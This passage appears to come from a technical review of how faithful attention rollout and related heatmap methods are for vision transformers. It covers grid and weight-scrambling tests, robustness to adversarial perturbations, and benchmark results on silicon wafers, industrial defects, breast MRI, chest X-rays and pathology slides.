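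On single photographs, Böhle and colleagues zeroed up to a quarter of the pixels in order of the scores each method gave them. Rollout again came second to the built-in explanations, with about half their score, so it was informative about B-cos transformers when only one class mattered. The result may not hold for ViT-Base, because these B-cos models place their attention layers on top of a convolutional network and each token already covers more than a small square of the picture.

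For ordinary transformers, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, report how often a map's highest point falls in the right place in a grid. They tested only class-specific methods. LeGrad adds up the gradients of the class score with respect to the attention weights of each layer, and DAVE, their own method, is a modified input gradient. The scores are percentages:

| Method | ViT-Base | DeiT-B | DeiT-III | DINO |
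|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input multiplied by gradient | 33 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| LeGrad | 48 | 43 | 35 | 29 |
| Gradient and relevance method | 55 | 55 | 52 | 50 |
| AttnLRP | 58 | 55 | 54 | 37 |
| DAVE | 60 | 64 | 66 | 51 |

In a grid of four, a class-agnostic map would score 25 on this version too, since its highest point lies in one cell and so is right for at most one of the four classes. Most class-specific methods score well above 25, but even the best method puts its highest point in the wrong place about a third of the time or more.

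Hesse and colleagues object that grids are unlike the images a classifier was trained on. This is a particular problem for vision transformers, which need a fixed input size. Böhle and colleagues had to shrink each grid to 224 by 224 pixels, leaving 112 by 112 for each photograph. At that size, ViT-Base would divide each photograph into 49 patches instead of the usual 196.

The grid also doesn't guarantee that the evidence is where the experimenter thinks it is. Attention can mix information from all four cells, and a classifier may well count the water in the swan's cell as evidence for "boat", the class shown in another cell. A faithful map would then lose points for highlighting that water.

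A stricter design cuts the other cells off from the output, so any score outside the correct cell must be an error. In a transformer, this requires masking the attention weights in every layer. If the model ignored the other cells' tokens only at the end, their content would already have spread to the remaining tokens.

With such a mask, tokens outside a cut-off cell give no weight to the tokens inside it. Raw attention is therefore zero in the cell, and so is rollout, because every path from the CLS token into the cell includes a zero weight. Both maps are guaranteed to pass the test. The design can catch gradient or relevance methods that wrongly assign scores to unconnected regions, but for attention maps it confirms only that zero weights produce zero scores.

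### Scrambling the weights

Weight randomisation changes the model while keeping the images the same. The experimenter replaces the learned weights with random numbers, usually starting at the classifier and working back towards the input, and compares the new heatmap with the original after each step. If the heatmap stays the same, it can't explain anything those weights do.

For attention maps, the results of the first steps follow from the formulas. Scrambling the final linear layer makes the predictions meaningless but leaves raw attention and rollout exactly the same. The same is true of scrambling the last transformer layer's value and output matrices and its feed-forward layer, because the model uses them only after it has computed its last attention weights. In ViT-Base, these parts contain about five sixths of that layer's weights.

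The next step is to scramble the matrices that produce the last layer's queries and keys, which can change raw attention completely. Rollout can change much less, because the last layer only sets the weights for averaging the rows of the earlier layers' product, and half of that weight stays on the CLS token's own row. If κ is the Dobrushin coefficient of that product, at most κ/2 of the rollout map's total weight can move. With κ = 0.1, that is 5 per cent, and the rollout heatmaps before and after scrambling would look almost identical.

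Scrambling earlier layers changes the tokens, and therefore the attention weights in every later layer. How much this changes the heatmaps has to be measured for each model.

A map that changes a lot when the model's weights are scrambled may still be unfaithful. Suppose the scores of a perfectly faithful map are reversed, so that the most important patch gets the lowest score. Scrambling the weights then changes the reversed map exactly as much as the original, so it passes a rank-based test just as well, even though its ranking is backwards. Only a failure is therefore informative, and attention maps are certain to fail on the final layers. The test can use any photographs, which avoids the problem of artificial images, but it doesn't measure which patches matter to the intact model.

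Changing the attention weights directly tests something narrower. An experimenter could set the CLS token's last-layer weight on one position to zero, rescale the other weights to compensate, and record the change in the class score. That would show whether the model needed what the CLS token collected from that position. It would not show that the model needed the image patch at that position, because testing that requires changing the image. If a token in an empty patch of sky is storing information about the whole image, blocking it may change the class score a great deal even though repainting the sky changes nothing.

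### Stability under small changes to the image

Hu and colleagues change the photograph, but by amounts that people barely notice. Their examples show attention moving to the wrong region after such changes, and they regard this as a failure of faithfulness. They call a vision transformer faithful if two conditions hold for every change up to a given size. The first is that the k highest-scored patches stay mostly the same:

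(number of patches in both top-k lists) / k ≥ β.

With k = 20 and β = 0.8, at least 16 of the 20 patches must remain. The predicted probabilities must also stay close to the original ones.

To meet these conditions, they add random noise to the image and remove it with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into pictures. The cleaned image then goes to the transformer. They tested this against adversarial attacks, which search for the small change that does the most damage. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

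Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated the main ImageNet experiments. The table gives the overlap with object outlines for ViT-Base. The first three columns of scores are from the reproduction, and the last is from the original paper.

| Method | No attack | Attack | Attack, then denoising | Attack, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
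| Raw attention | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Rollout | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Gradient and relevance method | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The central finding held. Denoising improved the gradient and relevance map under attack from 0.52 to 0.58, compared with a rise from 0.62 to 0.65 in the original paper. In a pixel-removal test on 4,000 images, the order of the methods and the general trends also matched the original, although attack strength mattered less. The example heatmaps were nearly identical.

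Denoising improved both attention maps on ViT-Base but neither on DeiT, so the claim that it helps whichever map one uses held only in part. On DeiT, the overlap of raw attention fell from 0.44 to 0.38 and that of rollout stayed about the same, at 0.48 and 0.47, while that of the gradient and relevance method rose from 0.46 to 0.60. With denoising, a run over 4,276 images took about ten hours instead of one.

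Kurek and colleagues could not reproduce the original scores for the attention maps. In the original paper, raw attention's overlap rose from 0.46 without an attack to 0.54 under attack. They also noticed that neighbouring methods in the original table differ by almost exactly the same amount for every model and dataset. The Swin scores, for instance, are always 0.02 above those of the standard transformer. The original team told them that newer code existed but did not provide it, so the cause is unknown. Until someone explains the pattern, the reproduction is the better source for comparing raw attention with rollout.

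The reproduction's rollout scores depend on which code computes them. Without an attack, the code from the original team's demonstration gave an overlap of 0.60, and the code from Chefer and colleagues gave 0.55, matching their published figure.

Kurek and colleagues could not verify two of the theorems as stated, and they published revised versions. One theorem needed only a strict inequality in place of a non-strict one. They also objected to the word "faithful" and would call such a model "robust" instead.

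That objection seems right. A map that always highlights the middle of the picture is perfectly stable but explains nothing. An attack, however, is designed to change the classifier's answer. If it succeeds, the model is probably using different evidence, and a faithful map should move. Comparing the map with the outline of the original object then penalises it for correctly showing that change.

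If a photograph shifts by 20 pixels, the heatmap should shift with it, even when the model's answer stays the same. Wróbel and colleagues show an example in which AttnLRP and LeGrad highlight different features after a slight rotation and shift. DAVE reduces this inconsistency by averaging over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, but averaging makes a map steadier whether or not the original map was right.

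If two photographs look identical to a person and produce the same prediction, but their heatmaps highlight different regions, a user can't tell which heatmap to trust. The model may have several pieces of evidence that are each enough for the prediction, or the heatmap may change with details that don't affect the prediction. Removing each highlighted region and rerunning the model can help distinguish these cases.

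Adding noise and a diffusion model to an existing transformer creates a new classifier, which may rely on different details of the photograph than the transformer alone does. A steady heatmap from the combined system explains only that system, so anyone who deploys the transformer alone would need to test its heatmaps separately.

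## Audits on medical and industrial images

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs of everyday objects. Industrial and medical images differ in that a defect or tumour can be tiny, much of the picture may be empty, and one class is often just the absence of anything wrong. Engineers and doctors may look at a heatmap before deciding whether to trust a classifier. Rollout's strongest result comes from a May 2026 study of silicon wafers.

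### Defects on silicon wafers

A wafer map is an image showing which chips on a silicon disc are faulty. The faulty chips often form a pattern, such as a scratch or a ring around the edge. Jia and colleagues used a public collection of 172,950 labelled maps in nine classes. About 85 per cent of the maps belong to the class "None" (no defect pattern). They resized the maps to 64 by 64 pixels and trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer with twelve layers, from scratch. The model divides each map into 256 patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

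They trained the model three times from different random starting points and tested each copy on 198 maps, 22 from every class. The deletion test set pixels to zero and tracked the probability of the predicted class. Some methods were tested on only one of the three copies:

| Method on ViT-Tiny | Deletion, three copies | Deletion, one copy | Insertion, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | – | 0.093 | 0.818 |
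| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.689 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.367 | – | – |
| Random | – | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 0.492 | 0.488 |

Rollout was far better than random, and Grad-CAM was no better. Across the three copies, the deletion area ranged from 0.188 to 0.223 for rollout and from 0.340 to 0.401 for last-layer attention, so chance differences in training don't explain the gap. Removing the 5 per cent of pixels that rollout scored highest lowered the probability by 0.36 on average.

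Rollout did worst on the class "None", with an area of 0.593, compared with 0.07 to 0.35 on the eight defect classes. This is probably a limit of the test. A wafer without a defect pattern still has none after some of its chips disappear, so no heatmap could make the probability fall quickly.

### Does it help to use the model's own operations?

To explain the result, Jia and colleagues propose the native-readout hypothesis, that under a given removal method, an explanation should be more faithful the more directly it uses the operations by which the model reaches its decision. Rollout uses the attention matrices that carry information to the CLS token, while Grad-CAM reconstructs importance from gradients. They also applied Grad-CAM to a Swin transformer and two convolutional networks, where it had deletion areas of 0.43 to 0.53, compared with 0.48 to 0.51 for random maps.

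The hypothesis doesn't explain why rollout beat last-layer attention. Last-layer attention is at least as direct, because the model uses those weights but never computes rollout's product of averaged matrices. The other factor Jia and colleagues had considered, how finely a map divides the image, is the same for both maps. After further tests, they added a third factor, the number of layers a map combines. They attribute about 42 per cent of rollout's lead over Grad-CAM to using attention directly and 52 per cent to combining the layers, but they warn that these shares depend on which change comes first.

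Grad-CAM, which averages gradients, is also a weak baseline for a vision transformer. The study includes no map that multiplies attention by its gradients patch by patch. Such a map would show whether the poor results on wafers came from gradients themselves or only from how Grad-CAM uses them.

ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy did not explain the result. On the 140 maps that all four models classified correctly, rollout's deletion area was 0.216, almost the same as before. Accuracy could have mattered because ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four classifiers, and a weak classifier might rely on a few obvious pixels that any sharp heatmap would highlight.

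RISE's deletion area of 0.093 shows that rollout missed much of the evidence. RISE has an advantage on the deletion test because it works in nearly the same way, setting parts of the image to zero and measuring the probability. It also runs the classifier 4,000 times per image, while rollout runs it once. On the other three models, RISE scored between 0.091 and 0.130. The large differences between the models under their usual methods therefore came mostly from the methods, not from what the models had learned.

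### Blurring the wafers instead

Zero is a natural fill value for wafer maps because it is also the value of the empty background. When Jia and colleagues blurred the removed pixels instead, the two transformers fell behind the two convolutional networks:

| Model and method | Deletion, blur | Deletion, zero fill |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.559 | 0.486 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.681 | 0.544 |
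| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.693 | 0.221 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.700 | 0.440 |

Their explanation is that blurring a compact cluster of faulty chips leaves a smudge that the classifier can still recognise, so locating the cluster precisely does little to improve a map's score.

That is plausible, but the blur test had no random baseline. Without one, it is unclear whether 0.693 is a bad score for ViT-Tiny or whether blurring removes too little for any map to do well. The test also left out last-layer attention, so rollout's lead over it on wafers is known only for zero fill.

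### Defects in photographs

For a second test, Jia and colleagues used MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of objects and materials such as carpet, leather and transistors, with outlines of the defects. The models had learned from ImageNet first, and fine-tuning taught them to separate good items from defective ones. These are the results for a single ViT-Tiny on 200 photographs of defective items:

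| Method on ViT-Tiny | Deletion | Insertion | Overlap with defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, 8 by 8 grid | 0.656 | 0.792 | 0.116 |
| Rollout | 0.770 | 0.855 | 0.244 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.857 | – | – |

RISE scored better than both attention maps on deletion, but rollout scored better than RISE on insertion. RISE's advantage on deletion depended on the size of its masks. When tested on 50 photographs with finer grids, its deletion area rose to 0.989 with a 16 by 16 grid and 0.914 with a 32 by 32 grid, both worse than either attention map.

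The scores for another model, DenseNet121, suggest that the test itself worked badly on these photographs. RISE had a deletion area of 0.938 and an insertion area of 0.937, so the model gave a very high probability of a defect whichever pixels were missing. A classifier trained to spot anything unusual may well classify a photograph with blank areas as defective. If so, removing the real defect can't lower the probability much, and the deletion area is a poor measure of the heatmap's quality.

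Rollout had the highest overlap with the defect outlines. Grad-CAM scored between 0.10 and 0.14 on the other three models. The overlap scores are low partly because Jia and colleagues cut every map at its median, which marks about half of the image. If a defect covers 15 per cent of an image, a map that ranks every defect pixel above all the others scores only 0.15/0.50 = 0.30, and a random map scores about 0.13. Rollout therefore seems to have located defects fairly well, while Grad-CAM may have been close to chance.

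Among the usual methods for the four models, rollout had the best overlap and the worst deletion area. Jia and colleagues conclude that the transformer's attention covers the defect but does not rank the pixels by how much the model relies on them. The deletion scores are weak evidence for the second claim, both for the reason above and because they compare different models without random baselines.

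### Breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues tested both kinds of attention map on breast MRI scans in September 2026. Their classifier labels each scan as no lesion, benign or malignant. A pretrained vision transformer processes each slice, and a second transformer combines the slices. To get one map for the whole scan, they weighted each slice's attention map by the second transformer's attention to that slice. The classifier was right on 57 per cent of the 116 test scans.

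The comparison covered seven methods. Besides the attention maps, Grad-CAM, GMAR and gradient-weighted rollout, it included Grad-SAM, which weights attention by gradients, and HiResCAM, a version of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients first. Poolpol and colleagues also made a class-agnostic version of each gradient method by averaging its maps over the three classes. With attention masking as the removal method, the results were:

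| Method | Deletion, one class | Deletion, class-agnostic | Insertion, one class | Insertion, class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| GMAR | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Raw attention, last layer | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
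| Rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |

Random maps scored 0.512 on deletion and 0.505 on insertion. Rollout and last-layer attention were both clearly better than random on deletion, but on insertion their error margins overlapped with those of the random maps. The two methods scored almost the same, unlike on the wafers.

The first pitfall is comparing a map made for one class with a map that ignores class, as the class-agnostic versions show. Grad-CAM leads both attention maps by about 0.07 on deletion when it explains a single class, but trails them by about 0.06 when averaged over classes. Gradient-weighted rollout also loses its lead when averaged, and scores about the same as the attention maps. Much of both methods' advantage seems to come from targeting a specific class. The averaging may exaggerate this, because it also replaced positive gradients with absolute ones, which discards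 their sign. A doctor who wants to know why the model chose "malignant" needs a class-specific map, so the advantage is real for that purpose.

The second pitfall is the fill value. With black, all the gradient methods had deletion areas between 0.346 and 0.358, and random maps had 0.355, so the test did not distinguish informative maps from useless ones. Poolpol and colleagues had chosen a black far darker than anything in the scans, which probably disrupts the classifier wherever it appears. When they used each scan's own darkest value instead, the methods scored 0.32 to 0.39 and random maps 0.48. The fill also affected which method scored best. Gradient-weighted rollout was slightly ahead with black, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead with white or the darkest value, and the two tied when attention masking was used.

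They recommend attention masking as the most principled choice. But the comparison of fill values didn't include rollout or last-layer attention, so it's unknown how much the choice would change the results for either.

### Blood cells and breast ultrasound

Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient attention rollout (their name for gradient-weighted rollout) but did not test plain rollout. They fine-tuned four pretrained transformers to recognise eight types of blood cell, and separately to classify breast ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant. In their summary, Grad-CAM did better on every model in both the deletion and insertion tests.

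Their own figures are more mixed. Gradient-weighted rollout had the lower deletion area on the ViT and Swin models in both collections. On blood cells with ViT, for example, it scored 0.42 and Grad-CAM 0.60. Subtracting each deletion area from the matching insertion area shows how informative the maps were:

| Images and method | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, Grad-CAM | −0.16 | 0.22 | 0.48 | −0.30 |
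| Blood cells, gradient-weighted rollout | 0.02 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.04 |
| Ultrasound, Grad-CAM | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Ultrasound, gradient-weighted rollout | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

A random map should score near zero if both tests use the same fill value. By that standard, Grad-CAM was very informative on DINO and fairly informative on DeiT for blood cells. Its score on Swin was −0.30, far enough below zero that the map seems to have ranked the pixels in reverse order of importance. Gradient-weighted rollout scored close to zero in almost every case.

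That result is hard to reconcile with the breast MRI study, where the same method tied with Grad-CAM and clearly beat random maps. The removal method may explain the difference. Barekatain and Glocker masked pixels and Poolpol and colleagues masked attention, but neither group tried the other's procedure on its own models.

### Chest X-rays

On chest X-rays, gradient-weighted rollout did much better than Grad-CAM. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) tested both on a DeiT model that detects pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. The test replaced removed patches with patches from an X-ray in which the model detected no pneumothorax. On one collection, removing the highest-scored patches first gave an area of 0.04 for gradient-weighted rollout and 0.12 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Removing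 the lowest-scored patches first gave 0.67 for rollout and 0.37 for Grad-CAM (higher is better).

Gradient-weighted rollout and Grad-CAM both agreed poorly with expert outlines of pneumothorax. Averaged over a range of thresholds, 16 per cent of the area that gradient-weighted rollout marked lay inside the outline, compared with 11 per cent for Grad-CAM. On some X-rays, both maps highlighted a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. Part of the reason for the low agreement may therefore be that the model had learned to detect the treatment instead of the disease. If so, these maps correctly showed what drove the model's decision, even though they located the disease poorly.

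Three radiologists then judged 160 X-rays with and without maps. They rated 47 per cent of the gradient-weighted rollout maps useful and 39 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps. When the model had correctly found a pneumothorax, the ratings were nearly equal, at 52 and 51 per cent. The difference came from the model's mistakes, where the figures were 45 and 30 per cent. Seeing a map hardly changed the radiologists' own performance. Across all map types, they found 65 per cent of the pneumothoraces with a map and 64 per cent without.

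In *Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging*, Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) fine-tuned ViT-Base to classify lung X-rays as showing COVID-19, another lung infection or healthy lungs. On 300 X-rays, they removed random sets of pixels and measured how well each explanation's scores for those pixels correlated with the change in the model's output. The average correlation was 0.16 for the gradient and relevance method, 0.10 for plain rollout and 0.07 for LIME.

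Rollout's average correlation of 0.10 is probably not evidence of faithfulness. Because rollout ignores the class, Komorowski and colleagues took the absolute values of its correlations, but not of the other methods' correlations. If rollout's signed correlations were just noise around zero with a standard deviation of 0.125, their absolute values would average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.075, close to the 0.10 and 0.08 reported in the study.

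The main rollout maps in that study took the maximum over heads and discarded the lowest 99 per cent of the weights. Averaging the heads, as in the original method, scored 0.11 instead of 0.10 but highlighted nearly the whole X-ray. Komorowski and colleagues preferred the version with the maximum because it was easier to read, although it was no more faithful.

### Expert boxes on four kinds of medical image

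Chung and colleagues compared last-layer attention with boxes that medical experts drew around the diseased region in a wider range of images. The experts marked 50 images from each of four collections: bowel polyps, breast tumours on MRI, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone X-rays. The classifier was ViT-Base, trained on each collection either from scratch or after one of three kinds of pretraining on ImageNet.

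They scored the maps with a pointing game, which counts how often a map's brightest point falls inside the expert's box, and an overlap score, which compares the expert's box with the smallest box containing the brightest 5 per cent of pixels. Across the 16 combinations of images and training, attention scored higher on the pointing game ten times and the gradient and relevance method four times, with two ties. On overlap, the gradient and relevance method scored higher 13 times, including every case with a pretrained model. Attention maps were therefore good at finding one correct spot but worse at covering the region, perhaps because one stray bright patch can stretch the box across the picture.

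On breast tumours, attention maps had an overlap of only 0.04 to 0.07, although their brightest point fell on the tumour in 18 to 52 per cent of images. The scoring rule limits the overlap for small tumours, because it draws a box around the brightest 5 per cent of pixels, and that box always covers at least 5 per cent of the image. If a tumour's box covers 1 per cent, even a perfect map can't exceed an overlap of 0.2.

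### Pathology slides

A digital pathology slide can contain billions of pixels, too many for one vision transformer to process at once. Classifiers usually cut the slide into thousands of patches and convert each patch to a vector with a separate, pretrained network. A smaller model then combines the vectors into a prediction for the whole slide, usually with attention weights that indicate how much each patch contributes. Pathologists often see these weights displayed as a heatmap.

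Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, tested attention heatmaps on ten collections of slides with three types of combining model. They removed patches once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, then measured the area between the two resulting curves. The combining model accepts any number of patches, so they could remove patches without substituting a fill value. Attention heatmaps were unfaithful in almost all cases. Layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and Single, which scores each patch by the model's prediction for that patch alone, did consistently better.

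In an example from *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024), a model wrongly classified a slide of a head and neck tumour as negative for human papillomavirus. Relevance propagation showed evidence for the virus at the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside, which explained the mistake. Attention weights have no sign, so their heatmap couldn't separate the two regions.

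These results are strong evidence against attention heatmaps on slides but weaker evidence against rollout on ViT-Base. On slides, another large network has already processed each patch, and some of the models that combine the patches have only one attention step, so rollout has no layers to multiply.

Advice to pathologists does not yet reflect the benchmark in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (March 2026). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (August 2026) still credits attention with highlighting the patches that drive the decision. It recommends checking the maps against regions marked by experts and testing them across scanners, stains and hospitals. These checks are worthwhile for measuring localisation and stability, but they don't measure faithfulness.

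### Small lesions, sparse images and fine-tuned models

When a lesion is small, most of the evidence is in a few patches. The deletion score depends on whether the map ranks those patches at the very top, so one bright spot in empty background worsens the score more than it would with a large object. The wafer study gives weak evidence that size matters. Rollout on ViT-Tiny had a lower deletion area than Grad-CAM on the other models in eight of the nine classes, all but the one in which defects cover nearly the whole wafer, but this comparison is between different models. None of these studies compared the same maps on small and large lesions. Jia and colleagues suggest repeating the wafer experiment with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which would at least test the effect of patch size.

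Rollout may have an advantage on sparse images because a deleted pixel looks like ordinary background, so the deletion test removes evidence without adding anything unusual. The blur experiment is consistent with this explanation, since rollout's advantage over the other pairs of model and method vanished with a different fill. But the experiment changed only the fill, and testing sparseness itself would require putting the same defects on a textured background.

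The third explanation is that a model pretrained on ImageNet may keep much of its learned attention after fine-tuning, even if the new task relies on other features. Jia and colleagues suspect that this is why attention did worse on the MVTec photographs than on the wafers, where the model was trained from scratch. But the two experiments also differ in image type, number of classes and how well the deletion test worked. The team tried training the transformer from scratch on MVTec, but its balanced accuracy was only 55 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two classes.

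Chung and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of pretraining, because they varied it and kept the images the same. On polyps, the highest point of the attention map fell inside the expert's box in 96 per cent of images for the model trained from scratch and in 36 per cent after supervised pretraining, although the pretrained model was more accurate. On bone X-rays, the figures were 40 per cent from scratch and 94 per cent after supervised pretraining. Pretraining changes where attention falls, but not in a consistent direction. The experiment measured only localisation. Fine-tuning an ImageNet model on the wafer maps and repeating the deletion test would show whether pretraining makes rollout less faithful.
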